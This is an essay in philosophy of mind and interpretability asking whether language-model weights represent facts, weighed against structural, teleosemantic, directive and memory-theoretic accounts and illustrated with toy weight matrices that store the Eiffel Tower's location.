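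The researchers also caution that their evidence comes from artificial graphs and fairly small networks, and that extending it to natural language is far from simple. They think the associative view is enough for unrelated facts, and that the geometric view seems necessary only when facts depend on each other. This fits the comparison between monuments and metro lines. A model would be expected to store the tower's city as a separate association, and the evidence for geometry supports representation mainly for facts that belong to a system.

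Geometric storage also makes it harder to give each fact its own vehicle. Moving station C in the example would change its score with A, B and D at once, just as moving a town's dot on a map changes its distance from every other town. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that this makes geometrically stored facts difficult to edit. A geometry mirrors much more than an association in a matrix, which mirrors very little but can be easy to change on its own. Separate facts and rich resemblance may therefore tend to exclude each other in the same weights.

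### The parallel dispute about the brain

Philosophers have had a similar argument about predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when the predictions fail. The predictions come from a generative model, an inner model of how things in the world cause that input. Gładziejewski (2016) and Alex Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy (2018) argued that generative models are structural representations. On the usual account of how a brain could implement such a model, the strengths of the brain's connections store what the model has learned about the world. If that were enough for a structural representation, the weights of a language model, which are also learned by correcting predictions, might qualify too.

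Facchin (2021), in *Are Generative Models Structural Representations?*, replies that the claim currently lacks adequate justification. He finds only one existing argument for it and concludes that this argument doesn't establish the necessary similarity. He also considers several alternatives and finds them unconvincing.

In the metro example, a network that stores separate associations and one that stores a geometry can both predict which station comes next, but only the second mirrors distances along the line. Anyone who claims that a predictive network has an inner map must therefore examine the network itself, because its predictions may fit more than one way of storing the facts.

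### Receptors that meet the same conditions

Even if weights met all of Gładziejewski's conditions, they might not be representations. Facchin argues that some receptors meet those conditions too. The metal strip in a thermostat lengthens as the room warms, so the order of its lengths matches the order of the temperatures. Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski reply that the thermostat doesn't use this similarity. If we scrambled which length went with which temperature, the thermostat would work as before, provided that each length still switched the furnace on or off at the right temperature.

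Facchin answers that we can't scramble one similarity, order in time. If the temperature goes from cold to mild to hot, the strip must go through the corresponding states in the same order, or at some moment it will be in the wrong state. He concludes that every working receptor exploits a structural similarity. He also describes robots whose receptors guide them when they have no contact with the target, and one robot whose receptors register a mismatch between expected and actual input.

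He also imagines a smoke detector for a building where fires leave heavy fumes near the floor. A detector on the ceiling can't sense these fumes, so an engineer adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the fire burns and keeps the alarm ringing afterwards. Longer fires produce more fumes and leave more charge, so the charge tracks the fumes without touching them. The engineer can also add a timer and a heat sensor to switch off false alarms. Facchin argues that the capacitor then meets all four conditions, though it only powers the alarm, as a battery would. If he is right, meeting the conditions isn't enough to make something a representation.

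Morgan reaches a related conclusion by comparing the definitions of structural representations and receptors. He argues that, when the definitions are properly stated, anything that meets one also meets the other. He allows that structural representations may be genuine representations, but says that plants have them too, so they can't be what is special about minds. This last point barely weakens a claim about weights, because a store of facts could represent the world without being a mind.

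Artiga thinks the two sides are partly arguing about different things. A system can use states that happen to stand in a certain relation, or it can use the relation itself, as a traveller does when comparing distances on a map. He gives the example of a cell in a cricket's ear that fires 50 times faster when it picks up a bat's ultrasound. The cricket's success doesn't depend on the ratio between the two firing rates, because it would escape just as often if a drug made the cell fire 100 times faster instead, as long as the cell still responded to the same sounds.

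This also seems a good reply to Facchin's argument about time. The strip's states come in the right order because each is right when it occurs, and the thermostat never compares one moment with another. Facchin objects that it would be arbitrary to exclude similarities that unfold in time, but Artiga's distinction allows them as long as the system uses the relation. In any case, fixed weights have no order in time, so they can't qualify in the easy way that a thermostat might. They need a similarity that doesn't unfold in time, like that between a printed map and its territory.

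Artiga also has doubts about structural accounts. Philosophers can exclude simple detectors by requiring that a component be sensitive to the relation, that the system perform several kinds of operation on its vehicles, or that it use them when the target is absent. But then these requirements may be what makes something a representation, and similarity may contribute little, since detectors also have it. A system that meets one of the requirements may also not meet the others. An animal's body clock, for example, can keep time for days without daylight, though it may only be a detector of the time of day.

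A defender can reply that a plan made with a map succeeds because the map matches the streets, so similarity explains why using the map works when its target is absent. Artiga agrees that similarity helps explain this success and is probably necessary for such planning, but he doubts that it explains why something counts as a representation. We may not need to settle this for weights, because the embeddings in the star graph both mirror relations and let the network answer questions about paths it has never seen, while the tower's lone association does little of either.

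### Which structure a language model uses

Researchers have found many structural similarities inside language models. Williams describes work in which a model's activations for colour words roughly mirrored the similarities between colours, and other work in which activations followed the order of historical events. He warns against concluding that the models represent colours or history. The similarity could be a coincidence, or the model could be mirroring the statistics of words, which mirror the world because people write about it.

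Williams therefore requires of any such similarity that later processing be causally sensitive to the relation inside the model, and that the model's success depend on how well that relation matches the supposed target. For causal sensitivity, he cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions about capital cities. When a model answered "Warsaw" for Poland, certain layers added a particular vector to its activations. Adding the same vector while the model processed other countries often moved it towards their capitals, such as Beijing for China, though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. If a common shift relates the positions of countries and capitals inside the model, even a fact as arbitrary as a country's capital could belong to a larger structure that the model uses.

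Whether the match explains success depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but for a while most people keep writing "Warsaw". A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about the capital but correctly predicts what most people write. For Williams, as on Dretske's theory, a model's training history determines which standard applies, so later training on people's ratings of its answers gives more reason to expect structures whose function is to match the world. He also points out that a model trained only to predict text might still use a map of the world as an intermediate step, because facts about the world can help it predict what people will write.

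He proposes a test to distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could adjust the arrangement of a model's activations to match either the world or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improved performance more. Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this. They pushed activations for city names away from the positions that corresponded to the cities' true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the country. But they didn't try adjusting the activations to match word statistics more closely. They also scored the answers by whether they were geographically correct, although the models were trained only to predict text.

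All this work concerns activations, but researchers could run the same test on weights by moving the rows of an embedding table. The test would have to use cases where patterns in the text differ from the facts. Williams suggests Australia, which people may mention more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. The Eiffel Tower would be a poor choice because writers nearly always place it in Paris, so an arrangement of weights that matched the text would also match the world.

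## Use-based accounts and what in the network uses the weights

Structural accounts require a system to use the match between its inner states and the world, but use-based accounts explain representation by the use itself. A state represents something because part of the system uses it as a guide to how things are, and that part does its job well only when things are that way. If weights represent facts in this sense, something in the network must use the weights, and it is hard to say what.

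### Producers, consumers and task functions

Ruth Millikan's version of the idea is the best known. Vervet monkeys run into the trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call and look down when they hear the snake call. *Teleosemantics*, following Millikan, analyses each call as true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive. Running up a tree is a good response to a leopard, so the call that prompts it is about a leopard. Millikan calls the monkey that gives the call the producer and the monkeys that respond to it consumers, and the consumers' behaviour determines what the call means.

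Theories of this family are called teleosemantic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, they hold that a representation's content depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that use or produce it. Dretske's theory also appeals to functions, but it bases content on what a state indicated when the system recruited it, while Millikan's bases content on what has to be true for the consumer to succeed. On Millikan's theory, a call can be about leopards even if most calls are false alarms, because the climb is worthwhile only if there is a real leopard. Millikan also requires that the consumer have the function of doing something different when the representation occurs. A call that no monkey hears can still represent a leopard, because calls of its type have the function of changing what listeners do.

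Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from what the whole system achieves. He calls something a task function if a system does it robustly and does it because selection or learning has stabilised it. For example, a squirrel that has learned to reach a bird feeder can get there from many different branches. On his account, if a state in its brain correlates with the feeder's position, and that correlation helps explain how the squirrel reaches the feeder, the state represents the position. The relation can also be a structural match, like that between a map and a city.

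Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took conditions for representation that many of these philosophers share and adapted them so that researchers could test them on language models. Under these conditions, a pattern of activations represents a property of the model's inputs if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. In Harding's example of misrepresentation, a model that classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". Someone might explain the error by saying that the model took "waltzes" for a verb, which makes sense only if something inside the model can be wrong about a word.

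Harding divides a model at some layer into an upstream part, which produces the activations, and a downstream part, which takes them as input. To test for use, researchers remove only the information about one property from the activations and measure how well the downstream part still performs. When a model answers a question about the Eiffel Tower, the vector for Paris passes from an upstream part to a downstream part, so it plausibly represents the city on all three accounts.

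### The missing consumer

The weights don't pass between the two parts. The two-fact matrix turns the tower's key into (1, 1), and the later layers receive that output, not the matrix's four numbers. They would have done the same thing if a different matrix had produced the output or a researcher had inserted it by hand. On Millikan's scheme, therefore, the output seems to be the representation, and the matrix seems to be part of the producer. Similarly, a vervet's vocal cords help produce the leopard call, but no monkey responds to the cords themselves, and the cords don't represent leopards.

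The usual way of describing networks causally has the same effect. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from those of other variables. They use causal models to define when a network carries out a simpler, more abstract computation. Roughly, changes to the network must have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the abstract model.

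In one of their networks, the inputs stand for two shapes and two facial expressions, and the task is to compute whether the shapes match if and only if the faces do. The variables are four inputs, eight hidden units and an output. One hidden unit subtracts the second face's number from the first's, another subtracts the first from the second, and both replace negative results with zero. Faces coded 1 and 0 give the two units the values 1 and 0, and faces coded 1 and 1 give them 0 and 0, so the units are equal exactly when the faces match.

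Geiger and colleagues hold that these two units together represent whether the faces match. The units carry that information, the rest of the network uses it, and someone could set the units to values that don't fit the faces. The weights that make the units behave this way, 1 and −1, appear only inside the functions, and the analysis gives them no content.

Causal abstraction doesn't rule out weights as vehicles. Treating them as part of a causal model's functions rather than as variables may be only a convention. The definition of a causal model allows us to list weights as extra variables with constant values, and in a causal model of training we would have to, because training changes them. Geiger and colleagues also allow interventions that replace one function with another, which is what editing a weight does. They discuss a circuit in which no set of values could be the vehicle of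 a certain content, so the vehicle has to be understood through such replacements.

Listing the matrix as a variable doesn't supply a consumer for the weights either. The multiplication then has two inputs, the key and the matrix, instead of one, but we still have to ask whether it uses the matrix as a guide to where the tower is.

### Whether multiplying is reading

A defender of representation in weights can answer that the network does use its weights, because multiplying a matrix by a key is a way of reading the matrix. Suppose someone phones a library to ask where the Eiffel Tower is, and the librarian looks in a guidebook and answers "Paris". The librarian has used the guidebook as a representation, even though the caller never sees it. On this view, the later layers are like the caller, and it doesn't matter that they never receive the matrix.

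The way computers run networks gives this reply some support. The weights are stored in memory as numbers, and a processor fetches them and multiplies them by the activations. The same processor can multiply any other matrix, so there is a reader distinct from what it reads. But it reads the weights only as numbers, and would multiply them equally well if they were random or came from a network that recognises birds. Unlike Millikan's consumer, the processor doesn't need the tower to be in Paris in order to succeed.

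Whether a network fetches its weights also depends on the hardware. Engineers can build a network as an analogue circuit in which each weight is a fixed electrical resistance. Currents flow through the resistances and add up, and no weight is fetched. If reading requires fetching, the same network would represent the tower's location on a digital computer but not in the analogue circuit, even though it reached the same answers by the same calculation. A defender could say that passing a current through resistances is also reading, but then a coin rolling past the slots of a coin sorter would count as reading the slots.

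A better candidate for the consumer is the larger part of the model that includes whatever turns the question into a key, the multiplication, and the layers that turn the output into an answer. This part does have a job, which it does badly if the tower's key retrieves the wrong city. Its behaviour also seems to depend on the weights in the right way. Yetman says that a system can exploit the information in a state only if its behaviour can depend on that state in a way that fits the state's content. Someone who navigates by a map of Toronto exploits its information about the streets. Someone who can only use the map to soak up spilled milk doesn't, because the milk would disappear just as fast whatever streets were on the paper. Edited models gave the new city in response to most rephrasings of a question, so their behaviour depended on what the edit had put into the weights.

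A matrix's response to one key has a reasonable claim to be a representation under Yetman's sufficient conditions. It carries information if we compare training runs, it can make a difference of the right kind, it supports answers to many wordings, and it is part of the mechanism. But Yetman says behaviour depends on the state's occurrence, which suits a passing activation better than a fixed weight. The larger consumer also contains the weights it is supposed to use. Some old sewing machines take interchangeable discs whose bumps move the needle from side to side, and a different disc gives a different stitch. We can say that the machine follows a pattern stored on the disc, or just that the bumps push the needle. We can't decide between these descriptions by changing the disc and watching the stitches, and changing a model's weights has the same limitation.

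### The same matrix with different keys

The facts that a matrix stores also depend on what uses the matrix. The two-fact matrix has the rows (1.4, 0.2) and (−0.2, 1.4). Suppose three networks contain this matrix but differ in the vectors that the surrounding layers use for the tower, the gate and the two cities. In the second network, the tower and the gate have exchanged keys. In the third, they have exchanged keys and the two cities have also exchanged vectors.

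| Network | Tower's key | Vector for Paris | Output for the tower | City retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Paris |
| Second | (0.8, −0.6) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | Berlin |
| Third | (0.8, −0.6) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | Paris |

The matrix is the same in every row of the table, yet the second network gets the tower's location wrong and the other two get it right. Someone who had only its four numbers couldn't tell whether they contained something true about the tower, something false about it, or nothing about buildings.

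The matrix also responds to keys that no layer supplies. It returns (1.4, −0.2) for the key (1, 0) and (0.2, 1.4) for the key (0, 1). Neither output is a city's vector, but the first network will still give an answer if it chooses the city whose vector has the largest dot product with the output, as it would when keys overlap. The first output scores 1.2 for Paris and 1.6 for Berlin, so the network answers "Berlin". The second scores 1.6 for Paris and −1.2 for Berlin, so it answers "Paris". If every such response counted as a stored fact, the matrix would store the locations of countless buildings that don't exist. A use-based account can exclude these responses, because only the keys that the network supplies affect what it does.

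The dependence on keys means that a matrix has content only as part of a particular network, but this is not in itself an objection to representation in weights. The printed word "gift" means a present in English and poison in German, and it still has content. The network's other weights determine which key the words "Eiffel Tower" produce, so all the weights together fix far more than one matrix does, but they still only connect words with words. If the matrix's response is about the tower, that is because the key, which is an activation, is about the tower. On this view the weights get their content from the activations they connect, whereas activations are commonly seen as brief expressions of knowledge that the weights already contain.

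A 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues gives a more general reason to restrict the choice of keys. They proved that if any one-to-one redescription of a network's variables is allowed, however contrived, then under fairly weak assumptions a network that performs a task implements every algorithm for that task that could fit inside it. Geiger and colleagues don't consider this result disastrous, since each redescription shows how to control the network. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, and that this is more likely if the description uses vehicles native to the way the network works. For a weight matrix, the native vehicles would be its responses to the keys that the network supplies. An observer who may choose any keys can find almost any fact in the matrix, but will learn very little from this about what the network will answer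 next.

### Information that nothing uses

Use-based accounts have trouble with facts that a network stores but doesn't use. Developers sometimes train a model to stop giving certain facts, which they call unlearning. The model may stop giving a fact because its weights no longer store it, or because something prevents it from reaching the output. Suppose further training changes an early layer so that the tower's name no longer produces its key. The model stops answering "Paris", but the two-fact matrix hasn't changed.

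Deeb and Roger (2024) address this possibility in their work on facts recovered after unlearning. Recovery is good evidence that the weights still held the facts, as long as the recovery method didn't supply them. If researchers retrain a model on the locations of ten landmarks and it also regains the locations of ten others, which nobody could infer from the first ten, the other locations must have been in the weights already. Changing the early layer back would have this effect in the example, because it would restore the keys for every landmark at once.

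Gekhman and colleagues' 2025 work on knowledge that models don't express concerns the possibility that a model's activations favour the right answer to a question while its output is wrong. If a probe could pick out the right answer from the activations more often than the model gave it, that would suggest that the model had retrieved the fact from its weights but failed to use it in the last steps. The probe would have learned to use information that the model didn't, so on a use-based account this too would be better evidence of storage than of representation.

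The philosopher Robert Cummins and his colleagues call content that a system has but doesn't use unexploited content. For example, a hiker who learns to read contour lines can find the height of every hill on an old map. The heights were on the map before the hiker could use them, and learning to read contours would be hard to explain if they weren't. Someone who thinks that weights represent facts can likewise say that facts recovered after unlearning were represented in the weights before they were recovered.

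The hiker's map had other readers, and its makers drew the contours for them, but nothing outside a network ordinarily reads its weights. Structural accounts might still find unused content in a large geometry like the one that formed in the path-star experiments, but not in a single association. If no part of the network had ever supplied the tower's key, there would be no more reason to think the matrix's response to (0.6, 0.8) was about the tower than to think its response to (1, 0) was.

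Unlearned facts are different because the network was once able to use them. A theory that bases content on history, such as Millikan's, can say that the response keeps the content it acquired when something in the network used it, just as an alarm call keeps its content when nobody hears it. The theory can also cover facts that nobody has yet asked about, as long as the network has a working way to use them. A pattern that the network has never been able to use has no content on this theory. This seems about right, though it makes the content of the weights depend on a history that might not be detectable in the finished model.

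### When a stored fact is wrong

Suppose a model learns from its training text that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. It may have misrepresented the tower, or it may have stored the text accurately. On a use-based account, which of these is true depends on what the stored fact is for.

The 2026 paper *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* applies the teleosemantic test strictly. It argues that the activations of a model trained only to predict text represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), and that fine-tuning, the further training that turns such a model into a chatbot, shifts what they represent towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and in people's judgements of the model's answers. If weights inherit their content from activations, their accuracy is also measured against those statistics or beliefs, never directly against the world.

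In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a more generous conclusion from a similar theory. They require that a state carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes, and that evolution, learning or training has selected the state because it carries that information. They think fine-tuning for factual accuracy can satisfy the second condition, because the accuracy of an answer depends on how things are, and so states that help the model give true answers survive this training because of the information they carry.

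These standards usually coincide, but they diverge when the text is wrong, and diverge further when the people who rate the answers share its mistake.

| What the stored fact is supposed to match | Text has Rome, raters believe Paris | Text has Rome, raters believe Rome |
|---|---|---|
| The text | "Rome" is correct | "Rome" is correct |
| The raters' beliefs | "Rome" is wrong | "Rome" is correct |
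| The world | "Rome" is wrong | "Rome" is wrong |

In the last column, the raters would reward the answer "Rome", which suggests that training selects for agreement with them rather than for truth. A defender can reply that a single mistake doesn't determine what a practice selects for. Raters usually approve of true answers because they usually know the facts, just as climbing trees usually helps vervets because there are leopards nearby. But a leopard affects a monkey's survival directly, whereas the tower affects the reward only through the raters' beliefs. If we held those beliefs fixed and moved the tower, training would not change.

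Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, makes a related objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals without language, which evolution selected for success at tasks such as feeding and fleeing. By contrast, developers select language models for producing adequate language. On this view, the models' selection history is connected to the world through the human raters.

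Both Coelho Mollo and Millière and *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) point out that people also rely on others to be able to talk about many things. Hardly anyone has learned about quarks except from books and teachers. This is a good answer to the complaint that a model's causal links to the world are too indirect, but it doesn't answer Cojocariu's objection, which is about the model's history of selection. A stronger answer would appeal to training that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when developers reward a model for writing a program that runs correctly. Such training might give some of a model's states a function tied to how things are, but it would do little to give one to states that store facts like the location of a monument.

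Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough. They find this most plausible in domains with strict rules, such as board games, and the locations of monuments are not such a domain. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* also reports their suggestion that a model might acquire functions directed at the world during a conversation, from examples in the prompt. The weights can't acquire functions this way, because they don't change during the conversation.

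In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant treats the whole language model as scientists treat a climate model, and asks what it is a model of. He answers that it models a certain class of appropriate linguistic production, which the model's makers construct. This gives a different standard, by which "Rome" is a mistake if the makers wouldn't count it as appropriate. But a climate model represents the climate because scientists use it that way. Ruyant's answer is therefore about how people use the model, and it leaves open whether the weights represent anything for the network itself.

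If fine-tuning for accuracy does direct a model at the world, consumer-based theories explain better than Dretske's how this could extend to facts that nobody checks. Fine-tuning tests only a small fraction of what a model has stored, and on Dretske's theory each state needs its own history of recruitment. On Millikan's, it may be enough that the part of the model that answers questions has the function of answering them accurately and draws on everything in the store. Similarly, an encyclopedia entry that no editor has checked can still be wrong, because readers use the whole book to find out about the world. The missing-consumer problem remains, since it is unclear whether a network contains anything comparable to those readers.

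A model can also give a false answer without a false fact in its weights. Suppose the first network's matrix is correct, but an early layer confuses the two buildings and supplies the gate's key, (0.8, −0.6), when the question is about the tower. The matrix returns (1, −1), and the model answers "Berlin". It would give the same answer if the early layer worked properly and an edit had changed the matrix to place the tower in Berlin. The two faults need different repairs, because changing the matrix to fix the first would make its response to the gate's key wrong. The model would then misplace the gate whenever the early layer identified it correctly.

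The fault can also lie in how the model uses a fact it has retrieved. Yetman describes someone who has a good map of Toronto but reliably gets lost because they always align its compass rose backwards. Similarly, developers could train a model's last layers to give a wrong city for every landmark, and the model would need the correct location to avoid it every time. These distinctions give some content to the claim that the weights themselves are wrong, because we can use it to predict which questions the model will get wrong and which repair will help. However, someone who spoke only of faulty associations could make the same predictions.

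### Weights as instructions

Perhaps weights seem to lack a consumer because they are instructions rather than descriptions, since they determine what the network does with its input. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, calls states directive if they shape what a system does and descriptive if they carry information about the world. A blueprint is directive when it guides a builder, and so are the footprints on the floor of an airport body scanner, which show people where to stand.

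Ward argues that Ramsey's challenge applies to directive states too, so calling weights directive doesn't get around it. Nearly all of Ramsey's examples, and of philosophers' replies to him, concern descriptive states. Ward keeps two of his constraints, that an account of representation should stay close to the everyday notion and that it should make representations neither too common nor too rare. Ramsey denies that every receptor is a representation, and Ward likewise denies that every trigger is one. A trigger, in her terms, is a state that reliably brings about a certain behaviour. For example, the heart's contractions distribute oxygen without commanding the blood to do so, and a nerve cell in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract without representing the order "contract".

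Ward's own proposal starts from what directive content would explain. A state in the part of a monkey's brain that prepares movements can lead the monkey to grasp an object with different fingers and from different starting positions. This state helps explain why the monkey succeeds with objects of many shapes. Ward therefore counts a directive state as a representation if and only if it meets two conditions. It must be able to help bring about an outcome through different behaviours if circumstances change, even if it never actually does. It must also make a specific contribution, so that small differences in the state make small differences to the outcome. Brain states that keep the body balanced contribute to throwing a ball, but they don't represent throwing, because they contribute to nearly every other action as well.

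A single weight fails this test because it has only one way to contribute. It resembles Ward's example of the Watt governor, a device that controls a steam engine with spinning arms. The angle of the arms opens or closes a valve through linked parts. Ward denies that the angle represents the valve's opening, because it can move the valve in only one way. Weights that the model needs for grammar would also fail as instructions about the tower, for the same reason as the brain states that maintain balance.

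The matrix's response to the tower's key is a better candidate for a representation. The matrix always produces the same vector for that key, but later layers can use the vector to name the city in English or French, give directions or say which river is nearby. The state in the monkey's brain works in a similar way, since other parts of the brain adjust the movement to the object. The response is also fairly specific, because an edit can replace Paris with Berlin and leave most other answers unchanged.

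However, naming Paris in two languages may not count as two behaviours. Ward admits that her account has a general difficulty in deciding when behaviours differ. If we divide them finely enough, a heart beating at 80 beats a minute does something different from one beating at 90, and even the heart counts as a representation. She sketches two possible solutions. What researchers are trying to explain might determine which differences matter, though whether a state represents would then depend on the explanation. Or two behaviours might count as different only if whatever consumes the representation treats them differently. For weights, the second solution brings back the problem of finding a consumer.

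Some philosophers hold the opposite view, that a signal is more directive the more tightly it is tied to one response. On that view, weights would seem thoroughly directive. Ward replies that these philosophers assume the signal is a representation and ask only what kind of content it has. If tight coupling were the test for representation, the heart would pass it, though her account excludes the heart. She accepts that her account is revisionary and that, under it, many states that neuroscientists describe as commands have no content.

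Treating the stored location of the tower as an instruction raises another difficulty. A directive representation keeps an outcome steady while the behaviour varies. A model can use the tower's location to direct a tourist, to set a scene in a story or, if a user asks for a convincing lie, to pick a wrong but plausible city. These uses share no outcome that the stored item could be instructing the model to bring about. But they all depend on where the tower is, as we would expect if the stored item were a description.

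## Whether a store of facts must be readable and rewritable

A stored description is useful only if something can retrieve it. Gallistel and King (2010) build a theory of memory on this point in *Memory and the Computational Brain*. They argue that brains must contain an addressable read/write memory, as computers do, and that changes in the connections between neurons can't provide one. The weights of a neural network are modelled on those connections, so if the argument is right, it may count against representation in weights too.

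### The argument about brains

Gallistel and King start from the function of memory, which is to carry information forward in time for later computations to use. A desert ant, for example, keeps track of its position while it searches for food, then heads straight home once it has found some. Gallistel (2020), in *The physical basis of memory*, estimates that an ant walking a kilometre in one-millimetre paces updates its stored position about a million times, changing two numbers each time.

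According to Gallistel and King, the physical change that creates a memory must last, encode a value, and be readable by some mechanism. They complain that neuroscientists discuss only the first requirement. Reading also requires both an address, which the system uses to find an item, and the content stored there. Genes have both, since one part of a gene specifies a protein and another part, the promoter, gives the cell access to the first part. In a computer, the content of one item can also be the address of another. The entry for the Eiffel Tower could contain the address of the entry for Paris, so the system could move from one to the other.

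They think connection strengths meet these requirements poorly. Neuroscientists conceive of a stronger connection as a stronger association, and Gallistel argues that associations aren't facts. If we learn only that a brain associates two celebrities, JA and BP, we can't infer anything about them, whereas learning that JA is BP's former wife lets us infer that JA is neither a town nor a weather pattern.

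A code must also be invertible, meaning that what it stands for can be recovered from it. Gallistel makes this point about patterns of firing, but it applies to connection strengths as well. Suppose a connection grows by 2 units when a shock follows a tone quickly and by 1 unit when it follows slowly. A strength of 6 could result from three quick pairings or six slow ones, so the interval between tone and shock can't be recovered from the strength alone. Yet animals do learn such intervals, and can do so from a single pairing, as Gallistel and Balsam point out in *Time to rethink the neural mechanisms of learning and memory* (2013). In *The Coding Question* (2017), Gallistel says that nobody has proposed a code by which changeable synapses could store numbers. He suspects that memories lie in molecules inside neurons.

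### Replies from neuroscience

*Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reports substantial support for the view that synapses are the main site of memory storage in brains, though newer findings have raised doubts about it. *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* describes one such finding, in which a long-term memory in cultured neurons from the sea slug *Aplysia* persisted after researchers used drugs to eliminate the synapses that had formed during learning.

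This dispute has little bearing on language models, because they have nothing like molecules that could store the tower's location. Only the argument's conceptual claim, that connection strengths are the wrong sort of thing to encode a fact, applies to them.

Some models of synapses weaken that claim. Ostojic and Fusi (2013), in *Synaptic encoding of temporal contiguity*, show that in a large class of models, average connection strength rises with the probability that one event follows another. This strength can be read as a probability, although it blends many experiences and no single one can be recovered from it. *Remembering the “when”* describes models whose connections also preserve the age of a memory. In one of them, the connections formed during an event disappear after random delays, so the number of neurons that still respond to a cue indicates roughly how long ago the event happened.

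Gallistel and King also claim that neural networks lack addressable memory. The review *challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010) objects that they never define "neural network", and that digital computers, which have such a memory, are a very specialised kind of neural network. If so, whether a network has addressable memory depends on how its parts are connected.

### Reading a blend with the right key

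An associative memory with distinct keys is a more direct reply. Suppose an animal must remember that a shock follows a tone after 20 seconds and a light after 5 seconds. Let the tone have the key (0.6, 0.8) and the light the key (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying each key by its duration and adding the results gives two connection strengths, 16 and 13. Each strength combines both durations and equals neither, but the tone's key still retrieves 16 × 0.6 + 13 × 0.8 = 20, and the light's key retrieves 16 × 0.8 − 13 × 0.6 = 5.

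A fact therefore can't be read back from the blended strength of a single connection, but it can be read back from several connections together, using the right key. *Computational principles of memory* (Chaudhuri and Fiete, 2016) includes limited interference and correct retrieval from suitable cues among the requirements for a memory, and this small memory meets both.

A memory that averages experiences stored under the same key can't recover them individually. If a shock follows a tone after 20 seconds on Monday and 30 seconds on Tuesday, the memory will retrieve 25 seconds unless each day had its own key. This matters for remembering episodes, but much less for remembering the location of the Eiffel Tower, which is the same in nearly every text that mentions it.

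Gallistel and King could still object that a key isn't a full address. A computer can go through its addresses in order and list everything it has stored, whereas a matrix returns something for any key and contains no list of the keys in use. They could also object that a bare pairing of the tower with Paris, like the association between JA and BP, leaves out how the two are related. Combining a subject with a relation in the key solves this second problem, so that "tower, location" retrieves Paris and "tower, designer" retrieves a person. A transformer can also use what one layer retrieves to form the key for a later layer, getting from the tower to Paris and then to France, which is close to storing one item's address inside another.

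Training sets a network's weights, and the model normally can't change them during use. That would make weights useless for recording an ant's changing position, but it doesn't stop them from storing facts. Gallistel and King themselves describe the genome as a read-only memory, and a printed guidebook is read-only too. A memory must be rewritable to keep up with change, but not to represent something.

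### Memory traces and reconstruction

Philosophers have a similar dispute about memory traces, the lasting changes left by an experience that make it possible to recall it later. Felipe De Brigard, Sarah Robins and Markus Werning have written about whether traces have content or only dispose the brain to reconstruct an episode.

People can reconstruct an event from a trace whether or not the trace has content. A historian can reconstruct a battle from a few lines in a diary, which describe the battle and may describe it wrongly. A mechanic can reconstruct a collision from a dent in a car door, though the dent is only an effect of the collision. Both use general knowledge to fill the gaps. Memory can work this way too. Someone who remembers a childhood party may add a cake that was never there, because most parties have one. The memory then can't be a simple copy from storage, but the stored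 trace may still have content.

Someone who thinks traces have content could compare a weight matrix to the diary, since its response to the tower's key specifies a particular city and can specify the wrong one. An opponent could compare it to the dent and argue that the matrix is only disposed to produce the vector for Paris, and that nothing in the model is about Paris until it produces that vector.

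Reconstruction is a less convincing account of how a network recalls arbitrary facts than of how a person remembers a party. General knowledge suggests that a party had a cake, but it doesn't suggest which city a tower is in, so the weights must supply the whole answer. This doesn't refute the dispositional view, because a dent can also supply very specific information about a collision, but defenders of that view can't claim that the network mostly infers such facts.

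### Two kinds of lookup table

The simplest addressable store is a table with one row for each landmark. The Eiffel Tower's row contains "Paris", and a system can find that row by name, read it and overwrite it without changing the others. Few examples of a separately stored fact could be clearer, yet Yetman treats table lookup as the main alternative to representation.

We can resolve the puzzle by distinguishing two kinds of table. One pairs each question with its answer, such as "What city is the Eiffel Tower in?" with "Paris" and "Which river is near the Eiffel Tower?" with "the Seine". The other pairs the tower with its location, and the rest of the system uses that to work out the answer. If ten questions depend on where the tower is, and each can be worded in 20 ways, the table of answers needs 200 entries for them, while the table of locations needs one. If the tower moved, someone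 would have to correct all 200 answers but only one location.

Yetman's argument concerns tables of answers, from which a system retrieves its output instead of generating it. The entries are separate items, but the system only repeats them, so links between questions and answers explain everything it does. An entry in a table of locations, by contrast, can guide many different answers, which is the sort of robust behaviour Yetman's conditions require. A table entry can therefore be the clearest case of a stored item even though lookup is an alternative to representation, because the first claim is about storage and the second is about how a system produces its behaviour.

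Yetman's position is compatible with this. He says that language models, like computers and brains, sometimes rely on lookup, and claims only that they don't always. He also lists a series of weight values among the things that might be representations.

Gallistel and King object to tables for a different reason. A table holds only the answers entered in it, whereas a compact procedure generates answers from a rule. A 12 × 12 multiplication table has 144 entries and can't give 13 × 12, but long multiplication works for any pair of numbers. No table could list the infinitely many products. This is a poor objection to storing landmark locations in a table, because there are only so many landmarks and no rule generates their locations.

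### Memory layers

Memory layers build something like the table of locations into a network. The layers contain a very large number of learned keys and values, and each token draws on only the few values whose keys match it best. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) list several such designs in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* and say that these add a great deal of capacity for almost no extra computation.

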